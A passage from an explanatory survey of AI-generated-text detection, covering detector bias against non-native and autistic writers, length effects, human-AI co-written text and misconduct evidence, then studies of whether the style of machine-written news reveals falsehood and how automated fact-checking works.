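- **Open detectors:** Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ran from 0.0% for Binoculars to 25% for Fast-DetectGPT, 93% for OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector and 100% for a method based on word ranks.
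- **Other languages:** Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. Their essays had a higher average log perplexity than native pupils' essays (3.48 against 3.19), the reverse of the English result. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity and grammatical mistakes raise it, and Czech, with its many word endings, gives learners more chances to make mistakes.

Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison, so their rates can't be used to measure bias against non-native writers. They also used each detector's standard threshold, which can be far too low for academic prose. But they did test each manuscript before and after a native speaker edited it. Editing lowered the false positive rate of the classifier MAGE from 17% to 8% and raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. A detector's result can therefore change because a person edited the paper,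 even though its author is the same.

The 2023 figure of 61% shouldn't be applied to GPTZero or Pangram today, but the problem hasn't disappeared. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 systems more often labeled English learners' essays as machine-written. A school needs to know its detector's false positive rate for students like its own.

Other groups may be affected too. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran the old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general ones. The difference is small, and posting in a forum for autistic people is only a rough indication that someone is autistic. *BAID* (2025) extends such tests to age, dialect, disability and other characteristics.

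### Short passages carry less evidence

Each token gives a detector a little evidence, and most of it is noise. Suppose that the average token scores 0.1 standard deviations higher in machine text than in human text. Over $n$ independent tokens, the difference adds up to $0.1n$, while random variation grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The two kinds of text are then $0.1\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate and a base rate of 10%, length has this effect:

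| Tokens | Distance between human and machine text | Machine text caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 standard deviation | 9% | 51% |
| 400 | 2 standard deviations | 37% | 81% |
| 1,600 | 4 standard deviations | 95% | 91% |

Tokens in real text aren't independent, so actual gains from extra length are probably smaller. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), most methods needed at least about 100 words. One study the survey covers found that detectors reached their full performance at about 120 words, and another put the figure for ChatGPT and GPT-4 at about 200. These results are from models of 2024 or earlier.

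Joining several short texts can make a detector more accurate. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment in which joining ten tweets from one account raised a detector's accuracy from 80% to nearly 100%. This works if the same person or program wrote all the texts. If a student used ChatGPT for one homework answer out of ten, joining the answers would hide the one ChatGPT wrote.

A longer document reduces chance errors but not systematic ones. If a student's natural style resembles ChatGPT's, a longer essay gives the detector more of the same misleading evidence. Chambers and Kelley found that shorter posts were more likely to be flagged. But when they cut every post to 300 words, the gap between the two groups of forums remained (1.7% against 1.2%).

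### When a person and ChatGPT write together

Each text discussed so far had a single author. In *CHEAT*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested detectors on the three kinds of abstract described in the first section: those ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) generated from scratch, those it only polished, and those that mixed polished and original sentences.

The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of abstract from untouched human abstracts. The first two detectors were not trained on CHEAT. The last two were trained separately on each condition.

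| Detector | Generate | Polish | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| HC3 detector that also takes a question | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa, trained on CHEAT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PubMedBERT, trained on CHEAT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Polished text was hard to detect until a classifier was trained on examples of it. ChatGPT's polishing evidently leaves a strong trace in an abstract, even when every finding is the scientist's. Mixed text remained hard to detect, as one would expect when people wrote many of its sentences without ChatGPT.

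Current commercial detectors also detect this trace. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) gave 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 to Gemini 3 Flash and measured how often Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero flagged its output.

| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
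| Rewritten with the paper for context | 80% | 45% |
| New, written from the paper | 97% | 84% |

Karr and colleagues use the second row to represent editing that university guidelines allow. That is debatable, because their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct the grammar. Still, many researchers use AI this way, and a reader can't tell from a flag whether the scientist or the model wrote the first draft.

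They also tested untouched abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry abstracts. They take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period, so theologians may instead be using AI more than chemists are.

For people who polish their work with AI, the risk of being flagged may also depend on their language background and the model they choose. In Pratama's study, after ChatGPT o1 or Gemini 2.0 Pro improved the abstracts, GPTZero rated 25% of those by non-native authors as 100% AI, compared with 11% of those by native authors. It gave that rating to 28% of Gemini's versions and 8% of ChatGPT's. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) reports no such language gap. Detectors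 flagged 75% to 85% of AI-polished letters to a dermatology journal, whatever the authors' language background.

### What counts as AI-generated text?

It is unclear whether those flags on polished abstracts are mistakes. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no agreed definition of what they are trying to detect. One definition they quote includes any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include an essay whose commas a program had corrected. Other definitions cover only what a model outputs, and most detectors are trained on a narrow part of that output, the answers to simple requests.

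In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded every change. For most of the texts, the writers could ask a model, such as GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, to continue or revise a passage. The team kept 362 texts with a known origin for every token. On average, about half the tokens in a text came from AI, and authorship switched between human and AI about 23 times.

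A yes-or-no label for such a text requires a cut-off, $\tau$:

$$\text{label the text AI if } \frac{\text{tokens from AI}}{\text{all tokens}} \geq \tau$$

If a model wrote 160 of an essay's 400 tokens (40%), the essay counts as AI text when the cut-off $\tau$ is 0.1 and as human text when $\tau$ is 0.5. Better detection can't settle which label is right, because choosing $\tau$ means deciding how much AI use to permit. Many datasets are published without a stated cut-off. In two of them, DetectRL and Mixset, Dycke and colleagues found texts labelled as AI that contained no AI tokens.

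The cut-off also changes what a false positive means. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the false positive rates on these texts were 12% for GPTZero and 16% for Pangram, far above their usual rates. But many of the "human" texts were up to half machine-written, and the team counted a "mixed" verdict as AI, so some of those false positives were probably accurate descriptions of the text.

Many schools care more about what a student asked the model to do than about how much it wrote. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors against a rule that allowed AI to polish language but not to supply new sentences. GPTZero flagged 54% of the sentences the rule allowed, and Pangram flagged 60%. The detectors had only the finished text, in which a sentence polished by AI can look the same as one it generated.

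### Measuring the amount of editing

One alternative to a yes-or-no label is to estimate how much ChatGPT changed. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) proposed a score called the Polish Ratio, using 6,050 pairs of abstracts and their ChatGPT-polished versions. For training, the researchers measured the distance between the two versions of each abstract. One of their measures, the Jaccard distance, compares the sets of words $A$ and $B$ in the two versions:

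$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If ChatGPT changes "the results was very good" to "the results were excellent", the versions share two of their seven distinct words, so the distance is 0.71. An unedited abstract has a distance of 0. The trained model has to estimate the distance from the finished text alone, since an editor rarely has the original.

A score like this is more informative than a label, but it only measures how much the wording changed. Correcting the grammar of a badly written sentence can change most of its words without affecting its meaning, while adding the single word "not" can reverse a claim. A translation would score near 1 even if all the ideas came from the author.

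### What else can bear on a case

Evidence about how someone wrote a text can show things that the finished text can't. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the author has disclosed, and the author's explanation of the work.

A reader can use odds to combine such evidence with a flag. In the school example, a flag from the better detector puts the odds of machine authorship at 10 to 1. Suppose the document's version history shows three evenings of false starts and rewritten paragraphs, and such a history is 20 times as likely from a student who wrote the essay as from one who used ChatGPT. Dividing the odds by 20 gives 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The factor of 20 is a guess, as it would be in a real case, and a determined student could fake the history by retyping ChatGPT's answer slowly or asking it for drafts. A missing history is only weak evidence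 of ChatGPT use, because many people write in one sitting or paste from another program.

A conversation can test whether a student understands the essay's argument and sources. It's a fairer test of learning than of authorship, since a student may be too nervous to explain their own essay well, or may have prepared enough to explain one that ChatGPT wrote.

A reader's feeling that an essay "sounds like AI" is weaker support for a positive result than it seems. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated written content*, raters judged 30 texts of each of five kinds, from fully human to fully AI, and were right 19% of the time. Of the 30 human texts, they called 12 mixed and 13 AI. Some expert readers do far better, as described earlier. But even an expert's opinion isn't fully independent of a detector's score, because both may depend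 on the same formal style, and multiplying the odds for each would count that style twice.

### Should a score count as evidence of misconduct?

The case for using scores is stronger than it was in 2023. The best detectors rarely flag purely human writing, and people who suspect AI will act on their suspicions with or without a detector. Isley and colleagues studied an admissions office that did not use detectors. After they adjusted for hundreds of other facts about the applicants, each AI-written essay was still associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower. Admissions officers who were asked to pick out AI essays had an AUROC of only 0.70, measured against GPTZero's labels, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected. An honest applicant whose essay sounds artificial might be better off with a good detector than with a reader's unspoken suspicion.

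Opponents of AI detectors argue that the accused can't check a score. A plagiarism report includes the source a student supposedly copied, so anyone can compare it with the student's text, but Chambers and Kelley note that AI detection provides no such source. Kapadia, writing for the editing company Enago, says that journals may reject a flagged manuscript without letting its authors respond.

Detectors may also flag the wrong people. Karr and colleagues ran their texts through Undetectable AI, a program that disguises machine writing, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged at most 4% of the AI versions. If every cheat in the school example used such a program, a detector that caught 4% of them and had a 1% false positive rate would flag 4 cheats and 9 honest students, so only 31% of its flags would be right. Students who openly used AI to tidy their English would still be easy to flag.

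*AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, cites evidence on both sides, including a test with no false positives on 160 genuine student assignments, and concludes that no single accuracy figure applies everywhere. The test result is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 1.9%, which would mean hundreds of false accusations a year at a large university.

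According to Kapadia, Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after calculating that a 1% error rate would mean about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted in 2022 were wrongly flagged. Bias against non-native speakers was another reason. However, Chambers and Kelley cite a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly.

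A high score from a well-tested detector is a good reason to look more closely at a document, but it doesn't prove misconduct, which also depends on what the rules allowed and what the person did. Many journals let authors use AI to improve readability if they disclose it. Pratama suggests going further by having editors assume that AI helped polish every manuscript unless the authors state otherwise. Authors would still have to disclose any content that AI generated from scratch. Under that rule, a flag on a polished paper would conflict with the authors' statement only if they had declared that they used no AI.

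## Does the style of a machine-written text reveal whether it is false?

An editor who knows that ChatGPT wrote a text still doesn't know whether it is true. If false machine-written text had a style of its own, software could flag it without any information about its subject. Researchers had some reason to hope for this, because older studies had found that people write differently when they lie.

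### Why lies might show in the wording

Schuster and colleagues describe two decades of work on the language of deception. In 2009, Mihalcea and Strapparava found words strongly associated with true or false statements. Later researchers also analyzed parts of speech and sentence structure, and applied the method to news reports, political statements and social media posts. The usual explanation for the method's success is that people's language changes when they try to deceive someone.

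The evidence is weaker for news, even news written by people. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style distinguished extremely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 score of 0.78. The score for distinguishing fake news was only 0.46. One possible reason is that someone who sincerely repeats a false rumour isn't trying to deceive anyone, so they have no reason to write differently.

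The style of a language model's text may reveal even less about whether it is false. In the earlier example, the software picks "Sydney" as the capital of Australia by the same process it uses to pick "Canberra". Schuster's team argued that models produce "stylistically consistent text, regardless of underlying motive".

A user's request affects the wording, though, because the probability of every token depends on that request. If someone asks ChatGPT to invent a scandal, the request might leave traces throughout the article. No such traces would exist if ChatGPT made a mistake in answering an ordinary question, or if a user asked for ten suggestions and kept the false one.

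### True and false answers from one model

Schuster's team tested a hypothetical case in which an honest writer and an attacker both use Grover, a 2019 news generator, to extend CNN articles. The honest writer accepts only true additions, and the attacker accepts only false ones.

To produce the additions, the researchers put a question at the end of each article and took the first sentence Grover wrote in reply. They threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the others by hand, counting an answer as fake if it contained at least one false statement. They also deleted from each article the sentence that seemed to contain the correct answer, so the detector couldn't use it. Then they trained the largest Grover detector on some of the labelled answers and tested it on the rest.

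In a second experiment, the researchers altered *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and adding the same number of negations elsewhere. They used GPT-2 to find places where an extra negation would sound natural. In an altered article about Betsy DeVos's hearing to become US education secretary, she suggested that some school officials should "not" be allowed to carry guns, the opposite of what she suggested in the original.

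For comparison, they also trained the detector to recognise machine authorship.

| What the detector had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles from articles with one sentence added by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Human answers from Grover's answers | 83% |
| True answers from false answers, all by Grover | 71% |
| Original articles from articles with 2 altered negations | 53% |
| Original articles from articles with 6 altered negations | 65% |
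| Original articles from articles with 10 altered negations | 65% |

The detector could identify one machine-written sentence after 500 words by a person, but it could hardly tell when two altered negations had reversed an article's claims. The scores of 95% for detecting machine authorship and 71% for detecting falsehood come from different articles and generators. The fairest comparison uses only answers to questions about CNN articles, where authorship was still easier to detect than falsehood, but by a smaller margin (83% to 71%).

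Even the 71% probably overstates how well style reveals falsehood. An answer counts as fake if any statement in it is false, so longer answers are more likely to be fake. If each statement had a 20% chance of being false, 20% of one-statement answers would be fake, compared with 49% of three-statement answers. A simple classifier that used only the length of each answer was right 56% of the time, while always choosing the more common label would be right 51% of the time. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the Grover detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

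The researchers also gave about 100 of the answers to two volunteers. One had only the text, like the detector, and got an F1 score of 0.68, compared with the detector's 0.71. The other could consult outside sources and scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, the gap could be partly due to differences between the volunteers, but it's large enough to suggest that looking things up helps more than studying the prose.

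In a similar test on articles with two altered negations, readers achieved an F1 score of 0.74 with the negations highlighted. They recognised 91% of the original articles but only 59% of the altered ones. The researchers checked the altered articles that readers had missed and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them, so some of the "fake" articles may have contained no falsehood.

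Grover and GPT-2 are from 2019 and are far weaker than any model now in ChatGPT. Newer models make fewer clumsy errors, which would give a detector fewer clues, but newer detectors also contain more knowledge about the world. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how well detection could work today, but it shows that a detector can be excellent at recognising machine-written text and still be poor at recognising when that text is false.

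### A fake-news detector that mostly recognised ChatGPT

A study from the early months of ChatGPT seems at first to have found the opposite. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on real news by people, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT. Their main collection, GossipCop++, consists mostly of celebrity gossip, and a smaller one, PolitiFact++, covers politics.

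ChatGPT wrote each fake story from the headline and description of a human-written fake article, along with an instruction to fabricate a story. One example was a false report that Kim Kardashian and Kanye West were installing a panic room. The results were much more like human-written fakes than those from a bare request for fake news. On a similarity scale from 0% to 100%, the gossip stories scored 71.8%, compared with 1.2% for the bare request.

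The best detector on the gossip collection used DeBERTa-large, a network of the same general type as RoBERTa. It correctly labelled 99.9% of ChatGPT's fake articles, 67.6% of human fakes and 92.6% of human real news. The first figure may overstate how easy it is to detect machine-written falsehood, because the collection contained no *true* articles by ChatGPT. A detector could therefore score well by treating machine style as a sign of falsehood.

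Half the test articles were real news written by people, a quarter were fakes written by people, and a quarter were fakes written by ChatGPT. A program that labelled every machine-written article fake and every human-written article real would therefore have been right 75% of the time without assessing whether any article was true. DeBERTa-large was right 88% of the time.

The team then had ChatGPT paraphrase real news. The paraphrases stayed close to the originals in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but DeBERTa-large labelled 61.6% of them fake. If a website received 1,000 articles by ChatGPT, of which 100 were false, a detector with these error rates would flag nearly all the false articles and 554 of the 900 true ones. Only 15% of the articles it flagged would be false.

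The detector was using something besides authorship, because otherwise it would have labelled almost none of the paraphrases as real. With equal numbers of all four kinds of article, it would be about 75% accurate, compared with 50% for the program that only checks authorship.

Measurements of style support this explanation. Su and colleagues compared features such as punctuation, word length and emotional language, and found that ChatGPT's fake news differed from real news more than human-written fake news did. When they removed the features that differed between the two kinds of fake news from a simpler classifier, its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 86.5% on ChatGPT's fake news and rose from 47.3% to 53.9% on human-written fake news.

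Adding paraphrased real news to the training data worked much better. DeBERTa-large then correctly classified 94.1% of ChatGPT's paraphrases as real, up from 38.4%, and its accuracy on human-written fake news rose from 67.6% to 77.4%. Most of the bias evidently came from training data in which every machine-written article was false.

### What happens when the training mix changes

Su, Cardie and Nakov followed this up by varying both the real and the fake news in the training data, using collections with all four kinds of article. They compared three training regimes, meant to represent the past, present and future of journalism. In the first, people wrote all the real news. In the second, people wrote half and ChatGPT wrote half. In the third, ChatGPT paraphrased all of it. Within each regime, they raised ChatGPT's share of the *fake* news from 0% to 100%. The table shows how often the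 RoBERTa-large detector was right about each kind of gossip article.

| Real news in training | Fake news in training | Real, by people | Real, by ChatGPT | Fake, by people | Fake, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by people | All by people | 84% | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| All by people | One-third by ChatGPT | 77% | 22% | 80% | 99.6% |
| All by people | All by ChatGPT | 98% | 20% | 12% | 99.8% |
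| Half by ChatGPT | All by people | 76% | 97% | 80% | 20% |
| Half by ChatGPT | Half by ChatGPT | 67% | 87% | 84% | 99.3% |
| All by ChatGPT | All by people | 29% | 95% | 92% | 4% |
| All by ChatGPT | One-third by ChatGPT | 18% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| All by ChatGPT | All by ChatGPT | 85% | 86% | 44% | 99.5% |

When authorship was a good predictor of which training articles were fake, the detector classified articles mainly by who wrote them. After training on real news written only by people and fake news written only by ChatGPT, it missed 88% of human-written fakes. When the authors were swapped in training, it missed nearly all of ChatGPT's fakes.

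The largest change came when ChatGPT had written all the real news in the training data. The detector then caught 4.41% of ChatGPT's fakes if people had written all the fakes it was trained on, and 98.04% if ChatGPT had written a third of them. Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that truth may be easier to judge in machine-written articles than in human ones. But the same detector was right about only 18% of real news written by people, so it would have been useless on an ordinary news website.

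Training on human-written news alone gave the most balanced results, with at least 78% accuracy on every kind of article. Training on an even mix gave slightly higher average accuracy (84% compared with 82%) but wrongly flagged a third of real news written by people. The paper recommends training only on human-written articles when the detector will be used on news of the same kind.

The detector separated ChatGPT's real and fake articles fairly well, even though it was not trained on any machine-written text. This is the strongest evidence in the study that such a detector can learn something related to truth. The result held to some degree for the other networks, although one of the ten detectors detected only 58% of ChatGPT's fakes.

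But the detector may have learned to recognise subjects rather than falsehood. ChatGPT's fake articles used headlines from fakes written by people, and its real articles paraphrased real news written by people, so both kept the subjects of the originals. If rumours about celebrity break-ups were usually false in the human articles, a detector that learned to label such rumours false would also do well on ChatGPT's versions.

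The same detector did badly on political news, correctly labelling only 31% of the real articles written by people, down from 84% for gossip. Across all ten detectors, this figure ranged from 31% to 91%, but the one that reached 91% caught only 40% of the human-written political fakes. PolitiFact++ has only 97 articles in some groups, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a reliable sign of falsehood shouldn't depend so heavily on the story's topic.

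### Paraphrasing and fabricating are different tasks

The jump from 4% to 98% could also come from how ChatGPT produced the articles. It had paraphrased the real ones from a full text but fabricated the fake ones from a headline and a short description. A detector could separate the two groups by this difference alone, regardless of whether the articles were true. A fair experiment would need all four combinations below.

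| What ChatGPT did | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased an existing article | In GossipCop++ | Missing |
| Wrote a new article from a headline | Missing | In GossipCop++ |

If a detector trained on all four still separated the columns, it would be responding to something connected with truth, but if it could only separate the rows, it would be responding to the task.

Human-written real and fake gossip stories had similar distributions of length, but ChatGPT's fakes were shorter on average than its paraphrases and varied less in length. Su, Cardie and Nakov acknowledge that this might make it easier to tell whether a machine-written article is true. But the difference comes from the different tasks they gave ChatGPT, and an attacker could remove it by asking for a longer story.

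### Looking for traces of the prompt

A newer method makes deliberate use of the request behind a text. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection*, call it LIFE. It asks how probable an article would be if someone had told a language model to write fake news. It has three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that the article is fake, then does so again with each sentence removed in turn. LIFE keeps the ten sentences that make the most difference.
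2. An open model, Llama 2, receives an instruction such as a request to rewrite the article as confident fake news. The software records the probability of each original token in the selected sentences.
3. Another classifier uses the sequence of probabilities to label the article real or fake.

The first step measures each sentence's effect in log-odds. With $p(x)$ for the estimated chance that article $x$ is fake, and $x^{(-j)}$ for the article without sentence $j$, the effect is

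$$\Delta_j = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \ln\frac{p(x^{(-j)})}{1-p(x^{(-j)})}$$

If removing a sentence lowers the estimate from 80% to 60%, the effect in log-odds is 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98. A sentence with an effect near zero, such as a remark about the weather, is unlikely to be among the ten.

The average score in the second step is the logarithm of perplexity, but with an instruction $m$ placed before the text:

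$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid m, x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

ChatGPT's fake articles tended to score lower than its real ones, meaning they were more predictable after an instruction to write fake news. Wang, Yin and colleagues paired real and fake gossip articles of similar length and found a significant difference in 55% of the pairs, or 72% when they used only the selected sentences.

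LIFE, a prompt-based method, labelled 93.7% of ChatGPT's gossip articles correctly. This was slightly better than the best older method (90.8%) and an ordinary RoBERTa classifier (89.7%), both of which read only the finished text. On the political articles, LIFE led the next method by 1.7 percentage points, which is less than one article in a test set of about 46. It also did better than the older methods on text by GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Llama 2, with accuracies of 92% to 95%. None of these generators is recent, and the ChatGPT articles came from GPT-3.5.

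### Falsehood or an instruction to fabricate?

LIFE's main results come from the same kind of data as before, with paraphrased real articles and fabricated fake ones. Its score could therefore reveal which request ChatGPT had received. In principle, the best way to decide between two known requests is to compare the probability of the text under each:

$$\Lambda(x) = \ln\frac{p(x \mid \text{fabricate})}{p(x \mid \text{paraphrase})}$$

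If a sentence is four times as probable after a request to fabricate, $\Lambda$ is 1.39, whether or not the sentence is true. LIFE doesn't calculate this ratio, but its score is closely related to the numerator.

The team's checks fit this interpretation. Removing the malicious instruction reduced LIFE's accuracy more than removing the sentence selection did. Accuracy varied only between 92.9% and 94.0% across three versions of the malicious instruction. A harmless request to paraphrase produced different probabilities from the malicious ones. Wang, Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that malicious intent causes the pattern. But the check changed the instruction given to the scoring model, not the truth of the articles, so it can't show that LIFE responds to falsehood.

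Part of the pattern may come from the difference between paraphrasing and writing from scratch, rather than from malice. In the restaurant-review experiment described earlier, the reviews ChatGPT wrote from scratch were more predictable than the ones it only rephrased, probably because a paraphrase keeps some of a person's less predictable choices. ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news might therefore be less predictable than the fake news it wrote from scratch, even if the fake news had been true.

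A detector that recognizes when a model was told to write something false could still be useful. A social media company investigating a propaganda campaign might use it to find fabricated articles. But it would miss false statements that ChatGPT made by accident, such as its claim that Brian Hood had gone to prison. It might also flag a novelist's invented newspaper story, which deceives nobody.

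### MegaFake and labels that follow the request

*MegaFake* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger collection, generated from more varied requests. It holds 129,085 fake and 41,706 legitimate articles written by open models from the GLM and Llama families. The source articles are human-written gossip and political news from FakeNewsNet, the repository that also supplied GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++.

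| Request to the model | Label in MegaFake |
|---|---|
| Rewrite fake news in a neutral or professional tone | Fake |
| Rewrite legitimate news in a sensational or emotional tone, keeping its meaning | Fake |
| Change events, statements or numbers in legitimate news | Fake |
| Combine a fake and a legitimate article | Fake |
| Write a new story from the message of a fake or legitimate article | Fake |
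| Polish legitimate news without changing its meaning | Legitimate |
| Combine two legitimate articles in a summary | Legitimate |

MegaFake includes paraphrased false articles, which GossipCop++ lacks. But its labels depend on what the model was asked to write, not on whether the resulting article is true. If a model rewrites an accurate report about a film premiere in a sensational tabloid style, the result counts as fake even if every fact in it is correct. A detector that scores well on MegaFake may therefore be learning to recognise sensational prose rather than false claims.

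Detectors trained on MegaFake scored well on it. In tests that also included articles by people, an adapted version of Llama 3.1 correctly classified 91.6% of articles in the GLM half and 95.8% in the Llama half. But detectors did little better than guessing when they were trained on human-written news and tested on machine-written news, or the reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy of smaller networks | Accuracy of adapted language models |
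|---|---|---|---|
| MegaFake gossip | Human gossip | 50–52% | 46–52% |
| Human gossip | MegaFake gossip | 47–49% | 40–47% |
| MegaFake politics | Human politics | 52–54% | 61% |
| Human politics | MegaFake politics | 48–57% | 61% |

The 61% accuracy is no better than the other results. The models that reached it labelled almost every article legitimate and caught at most about 1% of the fakes. They scored that high only because about 60% of the test articles were legitimate.

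These results seem to contradict those of Su, Cardie and Nakov, whose detectors were trained on human-written gossip and also worked on gossip written by ChatGPT. The results probably differ because the teams made their fakes differently. In GossipCop++, a machine-written fake has the same subject as a human-written fake. In MegaFake, many fakes are made from legitimate news and keep its subjects and much of its content. A detector that had learned which subjects tend to be fake would therefore succeed on GossipCop++ and fail on MegaFake, whereas one that had learned to recognise falsehood itself should have done reasonably well on both, apart from the sensational rewrites with doubtful labels.

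Some of what models learned did carry over to other machine-written news. DeBERTa, trained on only 2,000 MegaFake articles, had an F1 score of 0.90 on about 3,000 articles from another collection. This could mean that machine-written fakes share signs of falsehood, or that different research teams used similar prompts to make them.

MegaFake's measurements of style also bear on the older idea that liars write differently. Human-written fakes averaged 15.4 words per sentence, and 5.4% of their words were emotional, compared with 23.1 words per sentence and 2.1% in machine-written fakes. Wang, Ng and colleagues conclude that people deceive by provoking emotion, while models imitate professional journalism. But the sentences in GLM's *legitimate* gossip articles were about as long as those in its fakes, with both averaging 23 to 25 words depending on the type.

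An attacker can change the style too. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* cites an experiment in which a language model rewrote fake news to sound like a reputable newspaper. The F1 scores of leading fake-news detectors fell by up to 38%.

### A test with newer models

Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested newer detectors on 6,798 fake articles from newer generators, most of them drafted by GPT-5-mini. They started with claims investigated by the fact-checking website Snopes and asked the generators for several kinds of falsehood. Another model then revised the drafts to make them more convincing. The detectors, which were general-purpose language models, had to decide from the text alone whether each article was fake. The table shows the share of fake articles they caught, with ranges covering two methods of revision.

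| How the generator made the fake | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a story on a given topic | 90–92% | 64–67% | 10–12% |
| Expanded a false claim | 95% | 88–89% | 29% |
| Slightly changed true facts | 61–66% | 46–52% | 1–2% |
| Put a true claim in the wrong context | 63–66% | 43–47% | 2% |
| Invented a context for a claim | 70–78% | 46–56% | 1–2% |
| Imitated an existing article | 75–77% | 60–64% | 12–13% |

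The newest models did far better than GPT-4o, but they still missed many articles that mixed truth and falsehood. Schuster's team had found the same weakness in much older systems by testing them on text with altered negations.

Unlike theirs, this experiment includes no true articles, so it can't measure false positives. A program that called everything fake would score 100% in every row. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o could come from newer models being more likely to label any article "fake", although that wouldn't explain why they did so much better on invented stories than on slightly altered ones.

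Wang, Koneru and colleagues also found that asking a generator to fabricate a story doesn't guarantee a false article. Two researchers checked 480 early drafts and flagged 49. In 17 of those, the generator had corrected the false claim instead of supporting it, and in another 18 the researchers couldn't establish whether the story was true. The team removed articles in which the generator corrected the claim, refused the request or said that the story was fictional. If they had labelled articles by the request alone, they would have marked some accurate ones as fake.

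When Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector, correctly called an article fake, its summaries of its reasoning most often mentioned factual inconsistencies or wrong names and organisations, rather than style. Revising an article to sound more like journalism, or adding true facts to it, made it harder to catch than adding fabricated quotations and citations. The team suggests that invented sources are easier to catch because they give a detector more claims to check.

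## How is a text checked for truth, and does it help to know first who wrote it?

Fact-checking is the alternative to judging a text by its style. A person or program compares each claim with evidence from outside the text, so the result shouldn't depend on how the text sounds.

### Checking a paragraph step by step

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, describe the standard design for automated fact-checking, which became established with a 2018 contest called FEVER. One program retrieves documents that bear on a claim. Another decides whether they support the claim, refute it or are not enough to judge it. With a whole text, someone also has to extract the claims first, which makes four steps:

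1. Pick out the checkable claims, leaving out opinions and splitting any sentence that makes more than one claim.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Compare the claim with the evidence, including names, dates and numbers.
4. Give a verdict, with "not enough evidence" as an option.

The following paragraph is an invented example: "Canberra is a pleasant city and the capital of Australia. Parliament moved there from Sydney in 1927. According to Harlow and Dean (2016), in the *Journal of Capital Studies*, the move cut the cost of government by 12%."

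| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Government websites agree | Supported |
| Parliament moved there in 1927 | Parliament's own history agrees | Supported |
| It moved from Sydney | It moved from Melbourne | Refuted |
| Harlow and Dean published this article | Library catalogues list no such article or journal | Reference apparently invented |
| The move cut costs by 12% | A search finds nothing either way | Not enough evidence |

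The word "pleasant" expresses an opinion, so it isn't on the list. The second sentence is half right, and a single verdict on it would hide that. The missing reference is a good reason to distrust the paragraph, but it doesn't prove the 12% figure false. A checker that had to label the figure "true" or "false" would be guessing.

The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of claims in a text. If a program correctly classifies 90% of claims as true or false and its errors are independent, it will get all the claims right in a text with five claims only 59% of the time.

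### Judging by publisher or by spread

Many fake news detectors don't look for evidence about the claims. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, major surveys divide the field into methods based on content, style, how a story spreads and the credibility of its source.

Judging a text by its publisher is quick, but disreputable publishers are sometimes right. The gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. The *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, first reported the politician John Edwards's affair, after mainstream newspapers and broadcasters had declined to pursue the story. A publisher's record is more useful in the second step above, when a checker decides which evidence to trust.

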